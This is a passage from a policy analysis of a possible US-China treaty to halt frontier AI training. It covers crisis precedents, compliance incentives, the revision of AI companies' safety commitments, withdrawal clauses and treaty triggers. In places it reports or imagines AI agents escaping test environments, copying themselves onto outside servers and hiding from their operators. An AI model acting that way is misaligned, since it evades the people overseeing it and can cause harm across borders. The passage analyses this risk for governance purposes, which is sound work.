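Public opinion probably isn't the main obstacle. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. About two-thirds oppose building data centres, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026), and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026.

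Neither result shows that voters would support a treaty. People often oppose data centres because of their electricity bills, and Gallup did not ask whether the United States should halt work at its best lab with Chinese inspectors present. A senator can reasonably infer that voting for limits is safe in general, but not how voters would react to an opponent's advertisement about surrendering to China.

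### What a low price buys

Governments have to do the least for a shelf-ready draft, and nothing if a research group writes it. If officials help, the draft is better evidence of what they would sign, but permission is harder to get, because an American diplomat would be working on something that sounds much like the scheme Trump rejected at the UN. Like Chatham House, Leicht recommends modular proposals, kept "in the drawer" for a crisis meeting. Drafting modular proposals is probably the most that officials could do at present.

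Step-by-step deals require slightly more from governments than shelf-ready drafts do, and they are the only approach that Washington and Beijing have agreed to. These deals give them further talks and a promised communication channel, but don't limit anyone's AI. A full conditional agreement would achieve far more, but neither government is offering to make the commitments it would require.

The United States and China might accept one part of a conditional agreement today. The Center for American Progress proposed that they define, narrowly at first, a "genuine security threat" from AI that would require them to slow down in future. In effect, they would negotiate the trigger first and leave the duty for later. China's state broadcaster had asked for much the same distinction, and the United States would not have to accept a pause. Negotiators would still fight over the wording, because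 both sides would know it could later bind them. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents but have not yet publicly defined an incident.

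## Whether a crisis brings agreement, and how fast each approach acts

Neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to limit its own AI today, so plans for a treaty mostly rely on a crisis to change their minds. Crises lead governments to change their minds less often than the best-known example suggests. Even when governments agree on a text, it can take years to become binding.

### How often a shock leads to a treaty

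Governments have responded to nuclear accidents in very different ways. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, and the US government overhauled its safety rules. Other governments studied the accident but negotiated no treaty, because very little radiation had escaped and the failures seemed specific to the United States. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. When Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, governments settled for a declaration.

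Epidemics have a similarly mixed record. After SARS in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which oblige nearly every country to report dangerous outbreaks. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no new treaty followed. COVID-19 led to a treaty, but governments took more than five years to adopt it and it is still not in force.

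The ozone layer is the most encouraging case. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Industry resisted global limits for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. By then the UN's environment programme had been running talks for years, and DuPont, the largest producer, had begun to support limits.

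When a treaty quickly followed a crisis, the harm had usually crossed borders, a trusted body could host the talks, and someone already had a workable remedy. Proof of the cause seems to matter less than one might expect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often a crisis leads to a treaty. People who write about AI keep citing them because they are famous, and a disaster becomes more famous when it leads to a treaty. Hardly anyone keeps a list of alarming events after which governments did nothing, so the true rate is probably lower than the familiar examples suggest.

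### Banks, ransomware and COVID-19

Chatham House bases its argument for preparing texts largely on three crises. It chose them because they differed in their global impact and in how governments responded, so they can illustrate what helps or hinders a response but not how often responses succeed.

The financial crisis of 2008 is the main example of a crisis that led to agreement. Every major economy was in trouble at once, experts understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and backed Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. One reform works much like a conditional agreement. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

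WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web domain. Britain then reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, which Chatham House counts as a domestic success. The attack changed little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

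COVID-19 is an example of a crisis that failed to bring agreement. Governments argued about where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce anything.

Judging these cases by whether the crisis produced a treaty would reverse this ranking, because the failure produced one and the two successes did not. The bank rules worked without a treaty because national regulators could write them into their own law and already had the power to discipline banks. An AI limit could be adopted the same way, but only in countries where some authority can order a lab to stop training.

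Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when:

- nobody can deny the problem
- it harms all the major powers equally
- it happens in a field whose experts people respect
- a body that can coordinate the response already exists.

The imagined escape of an AI agent does fairly well on this list because banks close in Chicago and Shanghai on the same day, and financial regulators know each other and have crisis procedures. But if banks closed only in Shanghai and the agent turned out to be American, Chinese leaders might suspect an attack, and the result would probably be more like the quarrel over COVID-19 than the response to the 2008 financial crisis.

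### From the shock to a binding text

Times in the table run from the date when each danger became public or officially an emergency, and are rounded to the nearest month. Basel III is not a treaty, so its last date is when countries were due to start applying it.

| Shock | Agreement | Time to adopted text | Time to entry into force | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification | 5 months | 6 months | Guidelines on reporting accidents |
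| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on emergency assistance | 5 months | 10 months | Guidelines on mutual aid |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 2 months | 10 years 6 months | Voluntary safety standards |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 8 months | A framework treaty signed two months earlier |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised health regulations | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months | A revision under way since 1995 |
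| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Basel III | 2 years 3 months | 4 years 4 months | Two earlier sets of Basel rules |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Amended health regulations | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months | The regulations revised after SARS |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Not in force after 6 years 10 months | No draft treaty |

The two conventions adopted soon after Chernobyl are the exception. They are also the best evidence for preparing a text in advance, better than the Kigali Amendment, which did not follow a sudden disaster.

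The IAEA had a plan from 1959 for helping countries after a radiation accident, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements on emergency aid, according to Watanabe in *Multilateral conventions*. It published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. So when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, governments had already discussed most of what a convention would need to cover.

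They also started quickly. The IAEA's board called for the two conventions on 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the accident. Watanabe reports that experts from 62 countries produced drafts within five weeks, finishing in mid-August. Governments adopted both conventions on 26 September. The experts could finish the drafts before the Soviet Union gave its full account of the accident on 25 August, because a duty to warn neighbouring countries is sensible whatever caused the explosion.

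The speed was due in large part to how little the conventions required. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a government to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, but not to close a reactor or admit an inspector. Most of the nuclear-armed states did not want to reveal military information, so reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. Some governments complained that the wording would allow delays like the one at Chernobyl.

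The drafters also required only three states to join before entry into force, which is why the notification convention took effect a month after its adoption. The United States did not become a party until October 1988, two and a half years after the accident. A limit on AI would do little until both the United States and China had joined, so the American date is the more useful guide.

Governments took much longer to agree to restraints on themselves. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges them to regulate their own nuclear power plants, came eight years after Chernobyl, and the end of the Cold War also helped bring it about. But an AI treaty that halts training is more like this convention than like a duty to notify other countries of an accident.

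### The annex that stopped a treaty

The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, but its members set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement only in December 2021. Negotiators held 13 formal rounds of talks before finishing the text on 16 April 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The World Health Assembly adopted it the following month.

The negotiators had left the hardest subject for an annex, which is supposed to settle how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. No country can sign the treaty until the annex is ready. In May 2026 governments agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). In November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The treaty then takes effect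 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it.

Chatham House's advice to leave a draft's hardest clauses for later carries a risk. The health negotiators postponed one difficult subject, and it has held up the whole treaty for a year and a half. Drafters who postpone a hard clause should at least let the rest of the text take effect without it.

The amended health regulations took effect faster because, under the WHO's constitution, new regulations bind every member that doesn't reject them before a deadline. The amendments were adopted in June 2024 and came into force in September 2025 without any country having to ratify them, although the United States rejected them. An AI treaty could use the same rule to update its technical annexes, but the rule would not speed up the first treaty, because governments must consent to the rule before it can bind them.

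### What governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 were a small test of how governments react to alarming AI incidents. American companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and acted on outside systems. The incidents did far less harm than the imagined escape, but they were roughly the kind of failure that safety researchers had warned about.

The AI employees' letter came in July, followed by OpenAI's temporary halt and Amodei's call for an industry slowdown in September. The US and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown, and Trump and Xi ended their summit on 25 September with the dialogue and the planned incident channel.

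Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary pledge (Silva, 2026, *Superintelligence Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

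The accord did lead to a deadline. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If they do, the first measures will come about three months after the signing, sooner than any treaty in the table took effect. But the measures cover only American companies, which could back out without violating a treaty.

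Neither government is known to have used a prepared treaty text, though by the time of the summit MIRI's draft had been public for ten months and the proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty for eighteen. The leaders chose something closer to a Cold War hotline. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, thinks this was the wrong model because nuclear weapons are held by a few states, in known places and under a chain of command, while most AI risk is not. The channel also seems to be only a line between Bessent and He, two senior politicians who can reassure each other quickly but can't read an AI agent's logs, and who seem to have no standing technical team to do it for them.

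The 2026 incidents were too mild to test Chatham House's theory. It is also hard to say how much they influenced the summit, where the leaders extended a trade truce as well. Governments and companies did reach agreements within about two months of the July letter, but everything they agreed on was light or voluntary. It would probably take a much worse incident for anyone to take up a draft that halts large training runs.

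### How far AI moves in the meantime

A treaty that takes eighteen months to ratify would be about average for the serious agreements in the table. The Montreal Protocol and the latest health amendments each took around sixteen months from adoption to entry into force, while the post-SARS regulations and the Convention on Nuclear Safety took more than two years.

If the American lead over China is seven months, towards the low end of Amodei's estimate, an eighteen-month ratification would take more than twice as long as the lead lasts. Suppose the two governments sign a treaty when only an American lab can build a certain dangerous system, and a Chinese lab can build it too seven months later. By the time the treaty enters into force, Chinese labs will have had the ability for eleven months. One of them may have released a model that anybody can download, in which case the halt would come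 too late to keep the system out of circulation.

The leading country could also change. A government that signed while ahead might have fallen behind by the time it ratifies, and see the bargain differently. Positions in AI do shift on this timescale. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to Yang. Popularity is a poor measure of ability, since cheap models attract a lot of traffic, but officials in Washington will still notice the change.

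AI abilities also grow during the wait. The UN panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become two to three times as long in the six months it took to bring the notification convention into force, and six to 23 times as long in eighteen months. Over the five years and four months it took to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, the extrapolation gives figures too large to be meaningful.

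The Chernobyl timetable might therefore be fast enough for AI, but most of the others would be too slow. A late treaty could still be worth having, because later systems may be more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm. Its thresholds would have to fit the AI that existed when it took effect, since numbers chosen in the week of the crisis would be out of date by then.

### What a conditional agreement speeds up

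The approaches save time at different steps. The table gives rough estimates for the imagined escape, assuming governments want to act and the conditional agreement is already in force.

| Step | Shelf-ready draft | Conditional agreement | Step-by-step approach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Days to months | Days to months | Days to months, with known people to call |
| Agree on a text | Days if governments have initialled it, months if not | No time | Months to years |
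| Make it binding | The same day with provisional application, otherwise months to years | No time | The same day with provisional application, otherwise months to years |
| Decide that the duty applies | No time, because signing settles it | Up to seven days under the sample clause | No time, because signing settles it |
| Stop the known training runs | About two days | About two days | About two days |
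| Find hidden runs and stray copies | Weeks or longer | Weeks or longer, but inspectors may already be at work | Weeks or longer |

A conditional agreement removes negotiation and ratification, which take up nearly all the time in the historical cases. START I shows why signing early is not enough. The American and Soviet presidents signed it in July 1991, but it entered into force only in 1994, as Wasil and colleagues note. The Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime, and four successor states had to take on its obligations. An AI treaty could face a similar problem if a leading company moved its data centres to a country that hadn't signed.

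A conditional agreement has less of an advantage over a good shelf-ready draft than it first appears to. If American and Chinese officials had initialled a text with a provisional application clause, and both countries had passed laws allowing them to stop a training run, the leaders could put a halt into effect within days. Under the sample clause, a conditional agreement could take up to nine days after the institutes reported, but neither leader could reopen the text that week. A draft written by a research group would take far longer to put into effect. Even with the IAEA's guidelines and staff to start from, governments needed five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions.

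A conditional agreement also has to be in place before the crisis, so its slow steps still take time. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986, and the protocol took effect 25 months later. If the United States and China began talks in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, their agreement would enter into force in early 2029. If a crisis came in 2027 or 2028, the agreement might be signed but would not yet be in force, which would leave it in much the same position as a shelf-ready draft. The two governments would therefore be wise to include provisional application from the start, so that the terms could apply before the agreement enters into force.

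A treaty can do little to speed up the investigation. The United States took seven months to formally blame North Korea for the WannaCry attack, doing so in December 2017. Governments wrote and adopted the Chernobyl conventions in less time than that. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. If an AI treaty required the parties to know whose model had escaped before they halted training, they could take just as long to halt. Drafters can avoid some of this delay by basing the duty to halt on what the agent did, such as copying itself to outside servers, and leaving blame for later.

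Preparation can shorten part of the delay after a crisis. Chatham House recommends joint investigations and rapid-response teams of technical experts from several countries, and suggests basing the teams in the network of AI safety institutes. This is practical because the institutes already work together. But China is outside the network, and its leaders would have little reason to accept a finding by American and British experts that an American model was not to blame. The step-by-step approach could help if it produced a team with Chinese members that had rehearsed an investigation before a real one was needed.

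Carrying out the duty also takes time. A company can stop a training run and save its progress within hours, and inspectors already in the building could confirm it the same day. If a developer is hiding a run, someone has to find the chips first. Chatham House also wants developers to build in "kill switches" that shut a system down in an emergency, but these work only where the developer still controls the machines. In the imagined case, copies of the agent are running on rented servers in a dozen countries. Even if every large training run in the United States and China stopped under the treaty by the end of the following week, technicians would still be calling hosting companies one by one to find the copies.

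## Whether a promise holds once the trigger is met

A conditional agreement saves time only if both governments do what they promised. They sign while the duty looks distant and imposes little burden, but they have to carry it out later, perhaps when they would gain the most by breaking it. Suppose an American lab meets the trigger in the sample clause months before any Chinese lab could. The president would have to stop the country's best lab just after it had built something nobody else has.

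A commitment is credible if the other side believes the state will keep it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two problems that apply equally to a promise to halt. AI may make a country so much stronger that penalties that would deter it today no longer matter. A country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes what the current leaders want.

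### A simple model of compliance

In the simplest model, a government keeps its promise if its expected loss from cheating, *pL*, is at least *B*, what it gains by continuing to train. Here *p* is the chance that others detect the cheating, and *L* is what the government loses if they do. If *p* is 60% and *L* is 50, in arbitrary units, the expected loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30.

| Situation | Expected loss (*pL*) | Gain from continuing (*B*) | Does the promise hold? |
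|---|---|---|---|
| At signing, with the trigger far off | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Trigger met, and the system gives a large advantage | 30 | 80 | No |
| Same, but the trigger also reveals a shared danger worth 50 to the state | 30 | 30 | Just |
| Same, but the state's new strength has halved *L* | 15 | 30 | No |

Better monitoring alone would not make the government in the second row keep its promise. Even if cheating were certain to be detected, the government would lose 50 and gain 80. For the same reason, it might openly refuse to halt rather than cheat in secret. With a 60% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed 133 to deter cheating.

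In the third row, the promise holds with no margin. If the chance of detection fell from 60% to 50%, the expected loss would drop to 25 and the promise would fail.

Real leaders don't calculate like this, and some governments keep promises out of habit or respect for law. The model is still useful because it shows that a government can sign in good faith and later break its promise only because *B* has grown, without any change of character.

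### Danger and advantage

Whether *B* grows or shrinks depends partly on what the trigger reveals. A government that learns its model can do the work of a whole research laboratory learns mainly that it is ahead, but if a test shows that the model copies itself to other machines and hides from its operators, the government learns that it might be the first victim.

Many results show both a danger and an advantage. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A finance minister would see this as a threat to the banks, while the head of an intelligence agency might see it as a weapon.

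Danger also lowers *B* only if halting reduces the danger. If a rival will build the same system anyway, a government that halts still faces most of the risk. If halting removes only a fifth of a danger worth 50, *B* falls from 80 to 70, and the promise fails. This is why Wagman argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

Drafters could therefore favour triggers that show a loss of control rather than raw ability. But a trigger set early enough for a halt to work may reveal too little danger to persuade anyone to comply.

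### How companies treated their own promises

AI companies have already faced a smaller version of this problem with their if-then commitments.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company could always revise the policy, but many readers took it as a firm promise to stop.

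Anthropic kept the promise when the burden of doing so was manageable. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against weapons-related misuse and the theft of model weights. Anthropic (2026) says the burden was reasonable, and that the company took precautions when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

Anthropic also changed the terms. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in October 2024 a model's ability to replicate by itself stopped triggering stricter safeguards automatically and became a "checkpoint" for further tests. Anthropic also reports that it completed one round of tests three days late and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In the month it introduced the stricter safeguards, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It gave reasons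 for these changes, some of them sensible, such as that rushing tests makes them worse, but it did not need a rival's consent to make any of the changes.

In February 2026, before the most demanding safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were due, Anthropic revised the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote that it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

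The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is acting safely, it must at least match them. Neither commitment covers a close race with one careless rival, so Anthropic no longer promises to pause in the situation where pausing would hurt it most.

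*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that a trigger had been met, its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected, that plausibly comes in large part from automation. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models.

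Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by keeping central logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and running ambitious security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already met one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, nearly three months early. The 2025 wording would have required the company to put adequate safeguards in place or stop.

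On 30 November, Anthropic postponed a model's release anyway. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company did so, and limited its own employees' use of the model, because its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions were not good enough. Anthropic may extend the delay in January. Amodei adds that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though he names no test for this.

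OpenAI's promises changed in a similar direction. In April 2025 it dropped its promise to stop developing a model that was still "critical" after safeguards, and instead required safeguards during the development of a critical model. The new version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

This framework was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused some frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that the company began rewriting the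 framework. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said that releasing it would require stronger safeguards.

So OpenAI made a real sacrifice when the trigger was close to being met, but began changing the rules at the same time. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

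Google DeepMind chose its safeguards case by case and had promised less from the start. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company recommended security levels for each dangerous ability but warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews beyond public releases to some large-scale internal uses of models.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise | Exception for rivals |
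|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Carry out a published safety plan, and delay in two situations | No promised delay in a close race with a careless rival |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model that is still "critical" after safeguards | Have safeguards in place while developing a critical model | May relax requirements if a rival releases without comparable protection |
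| Google DeepMind | Choose safeguards case by case | Recommended security levels and wider safety reviews | Adoption may depend on other companies |

All three companies wrote an exception for careless rivals, the problem a treaty is supposed to solve. If the same rule had bound every leading developer, Anthropic would have lost its main stated reason for dropping the promise. It might have dropped the promise anyway, because it also complained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous and that some of its planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

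### From companies to states

Companies are an imperfect guide to how states would behave. A company can rewrite its policy if its board approves, but a state cannot change a treaty's text alone, which should make its promise somewhat firmer than a company's.

On the other hand, a company can profit from restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay. Amodei says that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in those practices once they heard that this was why they had lost candidates. A president who halted the country's best lab would get no such reward, and the decision might decide the next election. Governments can also punish companies, but no higher authority can punish the United States or China.

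The temptation to break the promise would also be greater for a government. Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks, whereas the sample clause would stop all large training runs for up to 180 days, and a government would have to consider its military position as well as its economy.

Military alliances may be a better comparison, because they oblige states to act when an ally is attacked. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that states honoured about three-quarters of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found that states honoured about half, and a much smaller share after 1945. These figures probably make alliances look less reliable than they are, because attackers tend to choose victims whose allies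 seem unlikely to help.

One state can also keep a promise that another breaks. In 1839 Britain, Prussia and three other powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. In 1914 Germany, which had inherited Prussia's promise, invaded Belgium because the quickest route to Paris ran through it. Britain went to war, partly because it feared a hostile power on the Channel coast. An AI halt could divide its signatories in the same way if the leading country saw an opportunity in what the other saw as a threat.

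### Leaving lawfully

A government that regrets its promise may be able to leave the treaty without breaking it, because most treaties allow withdrawal. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 generally rules out leaving, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

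Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how limits on AI might end. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none of them set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover one state leaving before the goal is reached. Several nuclear treaties let a state leave if it explains which extraordinary events led it to do so, but the other parties can dispute the exit, as happened when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

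Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is on the short side, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

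Four months' notice would be too short for a halt. A government that gave notice on the day the trigger was met could restart training about two months before the 180-day halt in the sample clause was due to end. If officials saw that their best lab was six months from the trigger, they could also give notice then and leave the agreement before the duty to halt began. The twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft would cover the whole halt, and a government that wanted to leave before the trigger was met would have to predict its lab's progress a year ahead.

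States do leave treaties as their duties start to matter. The landmine ban of 1997 requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state at war when the notice expires has to stay until the war ends. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice while still at peace, because they feared Russia. Ukraine, already at war, announced it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

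An AI treaty could borrow the rule and say that no withdrawal takes effect during a halt. Drafters could set the notice period at four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is catching up, and at a year otherwise. A government could still leave well before the trigger, but its rivals would have a warning, which they wouldn't get if it cheated in secret.

The remaining legal ground for leaving a treaty is a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in its 1997 judgment on Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. Hungary cited new environmental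 knowledge, among other things, but the court found that such developments were not completely unforeseen.

A government would find it hard to use this argument against a conditional agreement. The treaty describes the dangerous ability, so nobody could claim its arrival was a surprise. Finke thinks a more likely ground would be that a country outside the agreement had gained a realistic chance to overtake the members. Drafters could remove that ground by describing this case in the treaty too and stating what the parties would do about it.

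If exits are too narrow, a government that sees no lawful way out may cheat instead. Finke expects violations to become more likely if an agreement leaves states too little control. He therefore recommends a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, with withdrawal possible in extraordinary circumstances. However, developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing for a burst of training.

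### What makes a promise stronger

Several measures would improve a government's odds of keeping its word, and each changes a different part of the model.

**Reciprocal duties** raise *L*. If both countries halt, a country that cheats risks the other ending its own halt, as well as sanctions. Reciprocal duties also make halting more worthwhile, because two halts remove more of the danger than one.

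**Monitoring from the first day** raises *p*, and inspectors who already know a lab's normal work will notice more when the trigger is met. But the monitored party should not control what they report. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators employee-like access. One of them, METR, published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American lab's word on that basis. Treaty inspectors would need a way to show the evidence to both governments without publishing it.

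**Sacrifices made in advance** help only if they affect the later choice. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state might make a sacrifice to look restrained, wait until it was strong enough, and then break its promise. Money it had already spent would do nothing to stop it. A better advance step would be to move most large AI chips into jointly monitored data centres, which leaves fewer for a secret run. Suppose this cuts *B* from 80 to 40, and inspectors raise the chance of detection to 90%. The expected loss is now 45, which is more than *B*, so the promise holds even if the trigger reveals no danger.

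More ambitious proposals would take away the parties' choice about whether to keep their promises. Finke describes schemes in which each party holds a key to the other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding the key. Such a system would depend much less on goodwill, but he assumes it won't be available. It would also make false alarms more harmful.

**Domestic law** helps protect a promise when a country's leader changes. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, but they cannot repeal a statute alone. In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could do the same for an AI treaty and order an agency to enforce the halt. A president might challenge the restriction in court, but that would take time and happen in public.

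Chinese law would constrain the Party leadership much less. Americans would therefore have to rely more on inspectors and chip controls than on Chinese statutes, while Chinese officials could be somewhat reassured by an American statute.

### Drafts and small steps

A government that rejects an unsigned draft breaks no promise. It might embarrass the diplomats who helped write the text, but it could accept that. In the model, the loss might be 5, too small to outweigh even the gain of 20 that governments faced at signing.

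A shelf-ready draft mostly avoids a long gap between making a promise and having to keep it. Leaders who sign it in a crisis already know roughly who is ahead and how bad the danger looks, so they are less likely to discover a week later that they must give up far more than they thought. But their fear can fade. If the banks reopen and a month passes quietly, the halt will start to look like a large sacrifice, so a treaty signed in panic will need inspectors and exit rules as much as one signed years before.

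Small steps give governments a different reason to keep their promises. If Washington ignored a serious alert from Beijing, it could expect fewer alerts in return, and both governments would want the channel to work in an emergency. That may be enough to make them keep a promise to call, but it is much too little to make either give up a large lead. The contacts would also make cheating on a later treaty easier to detect. Testers who had worked in each other's labs for three years would know which teams normally ran the largest jobs, and would quickly ask questions if those teams disappeared.

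## Whether triggers can be measured and gamed

A treaty trigger has to be something that two rival governments can measure in the same way and that neither can secretly adjust. A tester who knows a lab well may notice that something has changed there, but that suspicion is not enough for a treaty. Besides compute, capabilities and incidents, drafters could use the share of AI research that AI does itself, which is one of Wagman's early-warning indicators.

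| Trigger | What it measures | How early it is met | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Calculations used in training | Before or during training | The developer and its cloud company, with a rough outside check from chip sales and electricity use |
| Capability trigger | What a model can do in tests | Usually before any harm | The developer, which decides how much access testers get |
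| Incident trigger | Harm or loss of control | After the damage has begun | The company running the model, and sometimes the victim |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How far AI is speeding up its own development | Possibly long before the most dangerous systems exist | Almost entirely the developer |

The earliest warnings tend to be the weakest evidence of danger. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but they can't tell from the size what the model will do. Finke describes a similar problem with conditions for lifting limits on AI. The more accurately a condition reflects the risk, the harder it generally is to verify.

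### How a compute threshold ages

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulating models at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has the lowest threshold and would also ban models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes the highest. A proposal by Tolga Bilge would start regulating at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and ban all development above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

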